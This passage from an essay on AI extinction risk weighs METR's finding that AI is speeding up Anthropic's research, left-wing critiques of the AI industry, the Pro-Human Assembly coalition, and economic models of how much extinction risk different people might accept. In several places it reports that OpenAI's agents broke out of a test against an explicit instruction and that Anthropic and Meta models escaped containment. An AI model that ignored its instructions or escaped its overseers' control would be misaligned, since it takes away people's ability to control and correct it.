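The defence would still be pointless if extinction by AI were fictional, as Marx and some other critics say. Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are "not able to create superintelligent AI". If he is right, nobody has to worry about losing control of such a system.

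Two months later, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published the best evidence so far on one part of the question, whether AI is speeding up its own development. Lorica (2026) summarised the work in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over about eleven weeks, a small METR team examined results for Anthropic's released and unreleased models, along with the company's computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

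METR was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration in AI progress. It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no bottleneck that would obviously stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration and so was probably not looking to confirm what it already believed.

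Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that the finding may hold only for tasks a computer can grade, not for messier work. METR also said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

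Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that competitors wouldn't see it. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a critic may reasonably wonder about a company that chooses what the public sees of its own inspection. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access.

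METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August and concluded that it had understated the acceleration. That finding fits poorly with the theory that such companies exaggerate their products' power to impress investors, though Anthropic may have had other reasons to play the acceleration down, such as avoiding regulation.

#### From faster research to superintelligence

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out what a doubling implies. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI improves through larger training runs and better methods. If larger training runs didn't cause the acceleration, better methods must have been arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square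 root of labour, so labour would have to grow to roughly four to nine times its previous level.

Cotra raised her guess to about ten because discoveries get harder once the easier ones have been made. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated a gain of about twelve times. She said that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

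Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was more careful about what happens after that. He thought the assessment was strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence. Researchers still have to run experiments, and might run short of computing power even with unlimited ideas. He wrote that a doubling without such a shortage rules out the most pessimistic economic models, but that the shortage could still come later.

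#### What this says about extinction

Critics can no longer easily say, as they could a year earlier, that nobody has seen AI speed up its own development for any length of time. The METR assessment supports the first step of MIRI's argument, that AI could improve quickly beyond human ability, and makes Newport's unqualified claim much harder to defend. It doesn't prove him wrong, since AI can be good at tasks with clear answers without being good at everything.

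The assessment has almost no bearing on the later steps. A faster route to superintelligence is not evidence that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals, or that it would kill people if it did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low. Speed affects the risk of extinction mainly because it would leave less time to solve alignment and fewer of the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues were counting on.

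The breakout by OpenAI's agents in July is better evidence about control, because the agents ignored an explicit instruction. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Coxon considered it a warning shot and thought it had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down. But people found and stopped the agents, and nobody died, so the breakout supports only a small part of MIRI's story.

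Nobody will ever have direct evidence that AI can cause human extinction, because there would be no one left to collect it. Critics can fairly object that this makes the claim impossible to prove, but a risk can be assessed before it happens. Engineers assess the risk that a new reactor will melt down by testing its parts and asking how they could fail together. With AI, some parts of the danger now look real and others remain guesses. The claim is still unproven, but calling it fiction is harder to defend than it was in 2023.

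### The critics' reply

A critic can accept all of this, including the first row of the table, and still object to how people talk about the danger, because it may fall on everyone but only some people are creating it. In *Book Review* (2026), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for an Australian communist party, Alex M and Duncan B open with Musk, Altman and other billionaires "locked in a race" to build the technology. They didn't have to deny the danger to begin with the people responsible for it.

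The three conditions describe what happens to the victims, so they can't rebut Coxon's accusation against OpenAI and Anthropic.

MIRI would probably agree. It says that the industry's work on alignment often seems to serve "as a fig leaf to ward off regulation", and it wants governments to ban superintelligence worldwide. Someone trying to protect Anthropic's investors would be unlikely to write that. Yet *The Problem* also tells "humanity" what it will have to stop doing to survive, although most people have never trained an AI model and so can't stop training them.

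## The position that the danger is shared but its causes are not

Some writers on the left agree with MIRI that AI could kill everyone. They blame the companies building it, and they agree with critics like O'Sullivan about who profits in the meantime.

This is a minority view on the left. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* lists The Nation, The New Republic, n+1 and The New York Review of Books among the magazines that treat AI as a program that predicts words and understands nothing. The article compares this to the old argument against global warming that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the air and so can't matter much. It also objects that people who call AI a con treat capitalism as essentially fake, whereas socialists have usually thought that capitalists build powerful things and leave others to suffer the damage.

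### Lovely and the men who welcome a successor

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued for this position in the socialist magazine Jacobin. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024) opens with two men who don't seem to mind if machines replace people. Larry Page, the billionaire co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense" and "speciesist" (prejudiced in favour of one's own species). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards and formerly a senior scientist at Google DeepMind, said that "we should not resist succession". He told Lovely that human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

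In Lovely's essay, the word "humanity" separates an AI company's owner from everyone else, whereas critics say it puts them on the same side. If Page thinks protecting the species is sentimental, anyone who wants to protect it is against him. Yoshua Bengio told Lovely that Page and Sutton wanted to play "dice with humanity's future". Bengio thought it should be a crime to build AI systems that could overpower people and were designed to have their own interests.

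This charge is serious but fits few people. Page's remarks are second-hand, and Sutton was a researcher whose employers aren't bound by his views about evolution. Most AI executives say they want people to flourish. Altman told an interviewer in November 2023 that he didn't expect extinction and thought "we're heading towards the best world ever". To blame executives like him, Lovely had to argue that they endanger people despite meaning well.

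### How profit could cause the danger

Lovely's explanation is that companies keep "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear". An externality is a cost that a business imposes on other people, such as the waste a dye works dumps in a river. The owner of an AI company would die in an extinction too, but until then collects the profits without paying anyone for the risk.

Competition makes this worse. After Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Google declared a "code red", changed how much risk it would accept and rushed out its chatbot, Bard, over the objections of staff. Some employees had called it "a pathological liar". The episode shows how a company can override its employees' doubts when a rival moves first, although Bard itself didn't threaten anyone's survival. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said he didn't think people's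 intentions particularly mattered under that kind of pressure.

Investors can also change a company's goals. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about what it would do with their inventions. Google raised their pay and stock awards, and they stayed. A developer at another leading company told Lovely that its leaders wanted profit mainly as a way to raise money, since they expected AI to make money unnecessary. The investors who supplied the money then pressed them for profit.

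Lovely's best point is that the same qualities make AI both profitable and dangerous. Employers would love a system that never slept, needed no wages and could finish a long project unsupervised, but it would also be hard to stop if it pursued the wrong aim. By the time it was powerful enough to threaten everyone, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and Lovely thinks it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange than to shut it down. This is a good answer to Richards and colleagues, who expect people to notice the danger at various checkpoints and intervene, because somebody would have to give up a great deal of money at each one.

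Lovely concludes that "it's capitalism versus humanity". If he is right, nobody can fully explain the danger to humanity without mentioning the companies that profit from taking the risk. He compares them to ExxonMobil, which knew by 1977 that its product was warming the planet, then lied to the public while building its oil platforms higher to allow for rising seas.

That distinction is too neat, because states can compete without a profit motive. As E. P. Thompson pointed out, nobody in the Soviet Union made a profit from missiles, and it built thousands of them. Governments compete over AI as well. In September 2026, when leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said that regulating in a hurry would lose the race to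 China, which he called "a threat to every single American". State-owned AI laboratories in rival countries might race just as fast as private ones.

Lovely acknowledges that people build AI for glory as well as riches, and that any real solution needs the United States and China to cooperate. So profit is one cause among several, and some politicians are also responsible, but the people responsible are still a small part of humanity.

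### Phillips and Current Affairs

Leigh Phillips's essay in Jacobin, published after Jacob Coxon's resignation, addressed readers who thought the warnings were criti-hype. Phillips admitted that these readers had reason to be suspicious. The technology industry had recently oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and people had already heard false predictions of doom from overpopulation, the Y2K bug and black holes created by a particle collider.

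But Phillips thought the evidence had changed. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their models had also escaped containment. Some people raising alarms had no AI to sell, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who had warned about the risk to banks' systems. Lovely had made a similar point about the 2023 statement on extinction. It had nearly 700 signatories when he wrote, and he counted only one who ran a publicly traded company and none who worked for Amazon, Apple or IBM.

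This is good evidence that the warnings are more than advertising. It is weaker evidence of a risk of extinction, since a banking collapse would be terrible but wouldn't kill everyone. Phillips partly concedes this, writing that a reader can doubt extinction and still conclude that AI is far more dangerous than the sceptics admit.

Nathan Robinson, one of the sceptics Phillips quotes, asked how AI would kill "literally everyone on earth" and whether a robot would set up a secret virus lab. Robinson edits Current Affairs, whose essay on products that could wipe out humanity avoids having to answer his question. The essay's summary says AI risks many catastrophes "whether or not it will bring about our extinction", and asks why "ruthless private companies" should have so much power over the future.

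According to the argument in the essay's title, an executive who thinks his product might kill everyone shouldn't be making it, and one who doesn't think so should stop saying it. The argument depends only on what the company believes, so a reader can make it without knowing who is right about the danger. It works well as an accusation but is less useful for deciding what to do next, because someone who privately thinks extinction is impossible has little reason to support a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which could be expensive and hard to enforce.

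### Whether this answers the critics

The weak version of the critics' complaint was that warnings about "humanity" lead people to overlook who owns and profits from AI. Lovely and the Current Affairs essay mostly accept this and include the owners in their accounts of the danger. Bernie Sanders also includes them. In an August 2026 letter quoted in *If you don't think AI can wipe out humanity* (Obeidallah, 2026), Sanders told the heads of three AI companies that "your companies are losing control of the AI technology you are developing". He warned of disaster for everyone and made clear that he held them responsible.

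These writers concede that a sentence like the Center for AI Safety's leaves out something important, but they also show that people can use the word "humanity" without leaving it out.

This position won't satisfy people who hold the strong version and think the danger is invented. An essayist in The Nation (2026), for example, complained that Sanders was responding to stories the industry tells to exaggerate what its products can do.

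Naming the owners also doesn't take anything away from them. The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced would ban superintelligence and pause advanced research, but as Phillips describes it, the same people would still own the companies. The bill might be enough for someone whose main fear is extinction, but it would do little for Amazon's warehouse workers. Lovely has since written a book, *Obsolete*, which its publisher says includes a plan for deciding AI's future democratically.

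### The Pro-Human Assembly

If everyone is in danger, working with anyone who wants to prevent the harm seems sensible. On 15 September 2026, Sanders and several union leaders shared a stage with Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist and former Trump adviser, at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.

The organiser was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark that campaigns about the dangers of AI. It wanted to push Congress to act faster. According to NPR, the organisers told participants that they were "centering our common humanity". The participants NPR listed included Hollywood actors, religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

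The World Socialist Web Site, a hostile source, gives a detailed account of the day in Joseph Kishore's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026). The union speakers were Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation; Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers; and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Speakers from the Republican side included Senator Marsha Blackburn, Representative Chip Roy and the activist Amy Kremer, whose earlier group organised the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021, before the attack on the Capitol. Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other.

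Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both denounced technology oligarchs, according to Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders y Steve Bannon encabezan una “Asamblea Pro-Humanos”* (2026). Sanders said that in a supposed democracy, the public had played almost no part in a revolution that was transforming the world.

The speakers agreed on fairly general points. In March, FLI had issued 33 principles, including that humans should stay in charge of AI, people should keep their liberty and AI companies should be accountable. The AFT, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's technology institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The assembly launched a coalition of more than 50 organisations, which planned to lobby state legislatures in January. It also launched a campaign to "freeze AI", with a national walkout on 20 October.

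#### Why the unions joined

Union leaders had been explaining their interest in AI for months. Shuler called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime", according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. She said unions weren't against technology but were "anti-greed", and would press politicians in both parties. The AFL-CIO wants Republican votes, so it has an obvious reason to share a platform with Republicans.

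Weingarten gave a broader reason at an event with Sanders in the spring. According to the AFT, she said the issue was not just about jobs and that the human being must be in charge of society, "not a robot, and not a chatbot".

The critics would find Shuler's version much easier to accept, because "greed" implies that someone is being greedy. Weingarten's sentence sets human beings against robots, but human beings run the AI companies, and no robot is in charge of anything yet.

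### Two Marxist objections

Kishore accused Sanders and the union leaders of "politically legitimizing the fascist right". Marxists traditionally call this class collaboration, when leaders who are supposed to represent workers ally with the workers' opponents. He thought the alliance would disorient people who were angry at Trump and the political establishment, and leave them less able to resist either.

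His examples are uncomfortable. Blackburn has promised to deport immigrants "whether it takes planes, trains or starships". An immigrant who cleans a data centre is part of the humanity that Blackburn came to defend from AI, but Blackburn may still want her deported. Thompson's alliance against nuclear missiles was broad, but he wasn't trying to unite people this far apart.

Kishore also pointed out that FLI began with $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, in 2021. He thought it absurd for speakers to attack oligarchs at an event run by a group that oligarchs had funded. Lovely disclosed a much smaller tie of this kind in his essay. He once received a grant for other reporting from a fund that got some of its money from a foundation financed by a Facebook co-founder.

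FLI's funding is a reason to watch what it asks for, but the group doesn't obviously serve its donors' interests. Musk runs an AI company, and a freeze would presumably hurt it. The assembly wasn't doing Trump a favour either, since he opposed the curbs that Bannon and Sanders had come to demand. Kishore's stronger point is that standing beside Sanders may give Bannon a respectability that outlasts the argument over AI, and Sanders can't control how Bannon uses it.

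The other objection is to the danger itself. Wittekindt (2026) complained that Coxon had frightened people without proposing any concrete measures, in *Is AI going to kill us all?*, an article on marxist.com, the site of the Revolutionary Communist International. Coxon's worst fear was that AI would make itself more intelligent. Wittekindt called this impossible with today's technology, because models improve mainly when companies train bigger ones on more data, and several bottlenecks limit how fast they can do that. METR later found that AI was probably already speeding up Anthropic's research, which makes "impossible" hard to defend.

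Wittekindt's argument about ownership doesn't depend on any of that. AI models get their abilities from the books, computer code, art and forum posts that companies trained them on, which huge numbers of people had made. He describes the models as the product of "our collective, historical labour", which a few monopolies took without paying and now sell back to the public. Here "humanity" means the people who did the work and so have a claim on the proceeds. People contributed very unequally, and some have never written anything a company could copy. But AI's owners would have good reason to dislike this use of "we".

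### Whether demands about work and ownership survive

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, launched at the assembly, has the slogan "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." The slogan openly presents a conflict by setting the companies against the human race, a technique Carl Schmitt would have recognised. The coalition also asks who owns people's data and who captures the value that AI generates, as the critics do.

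Its plans are milder. Its five areas of work are coordinating policy, designing safer AI systems, cooperating with countries other than the United States and China, testing campaign messages, and shaping markets so that better AI brings broad economic benefits. None of these deals with who should own AI companies or how to strengthen unions. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) lists groups from investment and philanthropy among the members. They are unlikely to all agree to take AI companies away from their investors, and Chip Roy, a leader of the conservative House Freedom Caucus, is unlikely to vote for it.

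Demands about work have done better. The Economic Policy Institute published an appeal telling Congress that the well-being of workers and communities depended on its acting now, and FLI signed it along with the AFL-CIO, the AFT and the Communications Workers of America. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United and Schools Drop ICE, named after the agency that carries out deportations, among the partners for the October walkout. Those groups evidently thought they could campaign against AI without keeping quiet about wages or immigration. Kremer's current organisation, Humans First, isn't on the list, so the alliance may be looser in practice than it looked on stage.

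The bigger threat to labour's demands may come from disagreement among unions about AI. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that spending on data centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential building. One electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices. A coalition of 14 building unions announced a partnership with OpenAI in March, and some of those unions have lobbied against limits on data centres. The president of a union of office workers replied that labour should oppose data centres because of the technology they make possible.

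The AFT has its own partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Weingarten appeared at an event where Sanders unveiled a bill to halt data centre construction, but her union doesn't support a national halt. In June, Shuler told Axios that "you're either with workers or you're with millionaires" (*Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026). Other union leaders at the same convention made clear that they didn't support the halt either.

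Replacing "humanity" with "workers" doesn't solve the problem the critics describe. An electrician who wires a data centre and a clerk whose job is taken over by the AI running there are both workers, but for now the electrician gains from what threatens the clerk. A freeze on AI would probably put some electricians out of work, and Sanders and Roy would then have to agree on who should compensate them.

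## A shared danger with unequal stakes

Extinction would kill both the owner of an AI company and the woman who cleans its offices, but they could still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking, because he will make a fortune if nothing goes wrong and she may lose her job. Economists have tried to calculate how much danger people should accept in return for growth, and the same calculation shows how different the answers could be for these two people.

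### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, asked when a planner who wants the best result on average for a society should turn off an AI that makes everybody richer but might kill them all. Jones supposed that each year of use raises consumption by 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate, and carries a 1% chance of extinction. He admitted that his risk figures were "completely made up".

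Jones compares money with the risk of death by putting a dollar value on life. Economists typically value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. As people get richer, they care less about an extra dollar and more about staying alive. In Jones's model, the planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because at that point 10% growth no longer makes up for a 1% chance of losing everything.

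How soon that happens depends on how fast extra money loses its value. Economists often assume that each doubling of income makes a life better by the same amount, which they call logarithmic utility. On that assumption, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, until consumption has grown 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached one in three. If extra money loses its value fast enough that there is a ceiling on how good any income can make a life, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, the planner should not start at all on either assumption.

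If there were no limit to how much wealth could improve a life, an AI that could bring infinite wealth would be worth any risk short of certain death, a conclusion Jones found unappealing. If there is a limit, he calculated, society should refuse even infinite wealth when the risk is above about 7%, because an infinitely rich life would be only about a sixth better than an average American's life today.

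Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than money does. If an AI that brought 10% growth also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 instead of 100, the highest acceptable risk would rise from about 5% to 29%. The ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life, because they are the same kind of thing that extinction takes away.

In a later model, from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner gives up a substantial share of everyone's consumption to avoid even a tiny risk of extinction, especially if the planner cares a lot about the future.

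In these models, one planner chooses for everybody, and in Jones's model, everybody gets the same rise in consumption. Jones did expect the poor to be more willing than the rich to risk their lives for a much higher standard of living. That makes sense if the growth reaches the poor, but it may not. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider scenarios for the American economy in which AI costs people their jobs, widens inequality and gives the owners of capital a larger share of income.

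### The owner, the engineer and the worker

It is easy to apply Jones's arithmetic to one person at a time. The following example is an illustration with invented incomes.

Let being dead be worth 0 and being alive on an average income be worth 6. Call the value of a person's present life v, and suppose that AI multiplies her income by g if all goes well. With logarithmic utility, her life would then be worth v + ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. She gets this only if she survives, so the gamble is worth taking as long as the chance of surviving times (v + ln g) is at least v. The highest chance of extinction she should accept is therefore:

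ln g / (v + ln g)

A person on an average income who expects AI to make her 10% richer should accept at most a 1.6% risk of death. An owner with 100 times her income has a life worth about 10.6 on the same scale. If he expects to become ten times richer, he should accept a risk of at most about 18%. A worker who expects AI to cut his pay should accept no risk, since he would be worse off even if he survived.

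The owner accepts more risk because he gains more, not because he is rich. If AI doubled everybody's income, the person on an average income would accept a risk of about 10% and the owner only about 6%, because the owner already has a better life to lose.

However, the owner's 18% depends heavily on logarithmic utility. In Jones's version with a ceiling, a life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is income as a multiple of the average. The average life is still worth 6, but the owner's extra fortune is almost worthless to him.

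| Person | Income if all goes well | Highest acceptable chance of extinction, logarithmic utility | The same, with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | Up 10% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Owner, 100 times the average | Up tenfold | 18% | 0.1% |
| Engineer on an average income, with shares in the company | Up tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Average income | Doubled | 10% | 8% |
| Owner, 100 times the average | Doubled | 6% | 0.07% |
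| Worker | Falls | None | None |

If money can improve a person's life only up to a point, the engineer who isn't rich yet has the most reason to gamble. The owner should be more cautious than almost anyone, so if he presses on anyway, he is probably after something other than money. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, suspects that Dario Amodei is driven more by glory and ambition than by commercial incentives, though this is only a guess.

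Average figures can hide these differences. Imagine a town of 99 people on ordinary incomes and one owner. AI makes the 99 people 10% richer and the owner ten times richer. The town's average income rises more than fivefold, so someone could say "AI will make us five times richer" even though almost every resident gains only 10%. With logarithmic utility, a planner who looked only at the average would accept about a 20% chance of AI killing everyone in the town, while 99 of the 100 residents would refuse any chance above 1.6%.

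The example leaves out children and concern for future generations, and people who have either should accept less risk. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will help people live longer, and a real prospect of that should make most people accept more risk.

They also all know the odds, which nobody does with AI. The cleaner has no way to check the company's estimate, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* notes that, for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk.

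In the example, the money also arrives all at once. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the large gains to come slowly, because companies have to automate nearly every step of their work before growth takes off. Well before then, an AI that was superhuman only at writing software could do serious damage if somebody used it to hack the financial system. People might face the risk for years before they became much richer.

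Leaving out future generations also makes the owner look more reasonable than he is. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised to find that humanity could rationally gamble on a risk of a few percent, and added that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more. So an owner could be very afraid of dying and still take a bigger risk than would be good for everyone else.

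### People who can't wait

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) presents longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence. Bostrom had spent much of his career arguing for the importance of future generations, but here he considered only people alive now. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

Bostrom assumed that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence under human control would cure ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect to live about 1,400 years. Building it then raises life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

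He was not recommending a 97% gamble. He acknowledged that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. His more elaborate models account for this reluctance, and for the chance that researchers will make AI safer if they have more time. Under these models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully.

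The best date for superintelligence depends on how long a person has left to live, even among people who would die in the same disaster and get the same reward if it didn't happen. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the risk of extinction is 50% today and safety research reduces it by a twentieth each year, a person with 40 years left should want to wait about nine years, until the risk is down to 32%. If you put other lifespans into the same model, someone with ten years left should want superintelligence today, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years.

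Bostrom concluded that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. The poor have less to lose and tend to die earlier. Poor countries have younger populations, but he found that this narrows the gap in remaining years without closing it. Many egalitarians believe society should give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, which would be another reason to develop superintelligence sooner.

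This argument is awkward for critics who say the warnings ignore the poor, because it implies that a long pause would mainly suit people who already have good lives. But the argument depends on the poor getting the treatment. Bostrom mentions that the people who launch a superintelligence and the countries that lead might gain far more than others, but he treats this as outside the scope of his paper. In the comments on the online version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader asked why the calculations always give everyone the longer life.

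That objection is weaker if the treatment really offers 1,400 years of life. Someone with only a one-in-ten chance of getting it could accept a 77% risk of extinction and still gain expected years of life. The objection matters much more if the treatment adds only a couple of decades, or if some people have almost no chance of getting it. Another reader raised a worse possibility, a permanent dictatorship by the people who control AI. The poor would then have a great deal to lose, and living for centuries under that dictatorship might make their situation worse.

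A third reader complained that the surgery comparison leaves out what the patient wants. Many people want their children to have happy lives, or don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that he had considered love for children, and his paper suggests that love for ageing parents roughly offsets it. He added that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view overall.

His basic calculation also gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Jones's model does too, and he noted that many people feel the two should not count as equal. Most people would call the plan mass murder, however long the survivors lived. Whether the plan is acceptable depends at least partly on what one person may do to another without permission, which life expectancy doesn't measure.

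### What permission would mean

A heart patient normally has to agree to the operation. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a family in a taxi that reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver did ask them, whereas Häggström writes that Sam Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

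Asking everyone for consent is hard, because if each person could veto a project that might harm them, nobody could build a dam or an airport. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it leaves people unable to opt out. Häggström accepted this and asked instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In his later reply to Bostrom, he asked for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population and complained that Bostrom "says not a word about consent".

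Letting a majority decide would be much better than leaving the decision to a few executives, but there is no world election. A majority could also vote to risk the lives of people who had refused. If most voters were old or ill, they might reasonably choose an early launch whose risks far outweighed its benefits for the young, and children couldn't vote at all.

Häggström also warned against giving permission one product at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept at most a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". If each new model from each company were allowed its own 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

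Some people think the demand for consent would also rule out ordinary activities. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that someone who judges actions by moral rules would find it hard to oppose advanced AI without hypocrisy, because building it only raises the possibility that people will die. Driving does that too, and drivers don't ask every pedestrian for permission. But the risk to a pedestrian from any one driver is tiny, and most pedestrians benefit from living in a society with cars. Drivers also need a licence and insurance.

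The comparison suggests a more workable standard than a veto. People have a right not to be endangered by others, but there can be an exception if the danger is part of a fair arrangement that benefits them too. The person who becomes 10% richer might have no grounds to object to a 1% risk, but would have grounds to object to a 5% risk. The worker whose pay falls would have grounds to object to any risk, unless AI benefited him in some other way, such as by giving him a longer life.

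Sharing the money would change this, and a government could arrange it in advance. In the imaginary town, doubling the income of all 99 ordinary residents would take about a tenth of the owner's gain. With logarithmic utility, the risk the residents should accept would rise from 1.6% to about 10%, while the owner's would barely fall. A company that wanted people's consent could start by offering them a much larger share of the profits, though people would still be entitled to refuse.

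### The cost of delay

People who want to press ahead answer that nobody consented to cancer or old age either. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent those deaths, a government that delayed it by a year would also be choosing for those people.

This is the best argument against a long pause. The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.8% of the world's population. Even if AI could have saved all of them, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than it would let die if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the risk were 20% and a year of research cut it by a twentieth, or one percentage point, the delay would be worthwhile. If the risk were 10%, the same proportional cut would be half a point, which would not be enough unless one also counted future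 generations.

Bostrom's timing models imply about three times as many deaths from a short delay as his daily figure does. They turn 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one person in forty each year, or about 200 million deaths a year. Real deaths come later on average, because so many people are young.

Delaying superintelligence also wouldn't stop all medical progress. Researchers could keep using narrower AI systems to look for drugs, and Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing by other means would be a reason to wait longer. But for someone with a year to live, even a two-year pause probably means death, and she didn't consent to it, just as the cleaner didn't consent to the race.

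Häggström was 58 when he replied to Bostrom, so he probably has fewer years left than the 40 in Bostrom's model. The model implies that he should be in more of a hurry than most people, but he wants to wait, partly because he cares about people who haven't been born yet.

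## Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

Many critics object to extinction warnings because they think people have limited attention, and that worrying about a machine that might kill everyone leaves less of it for biased software, lost jobs or the companies responsible. Parts of this argument, known as the distraction argument, can be tested.

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, also said that AI's current problems deserved people's full attention. Meta was building large models, so the argument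 that talk of extinction distracts from current problems can suit an AI company too.

### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues put the argument into this form:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves. It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.
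2. If talk of existential risk does these things, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does today.

They ask whether each supposed effect is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and organised the Pro-Human Assembly. His affiliation is a reason to check their objections carefully, but not to dismiss them.

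Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction, because it both attracted investors and made more people worry about where AI was heading. Even if the warnings did bring in money, some of it could pay for work on present harms.

Executives are prominent in debates about AI, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in debates about their industries, even though they played down the dangers. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that executives owe their prominence to the money and power they already had. They concede that an executive who lobbies for self-regulation could distract people from current harms, but say companies do this whether or not anyone is talking about extinction.

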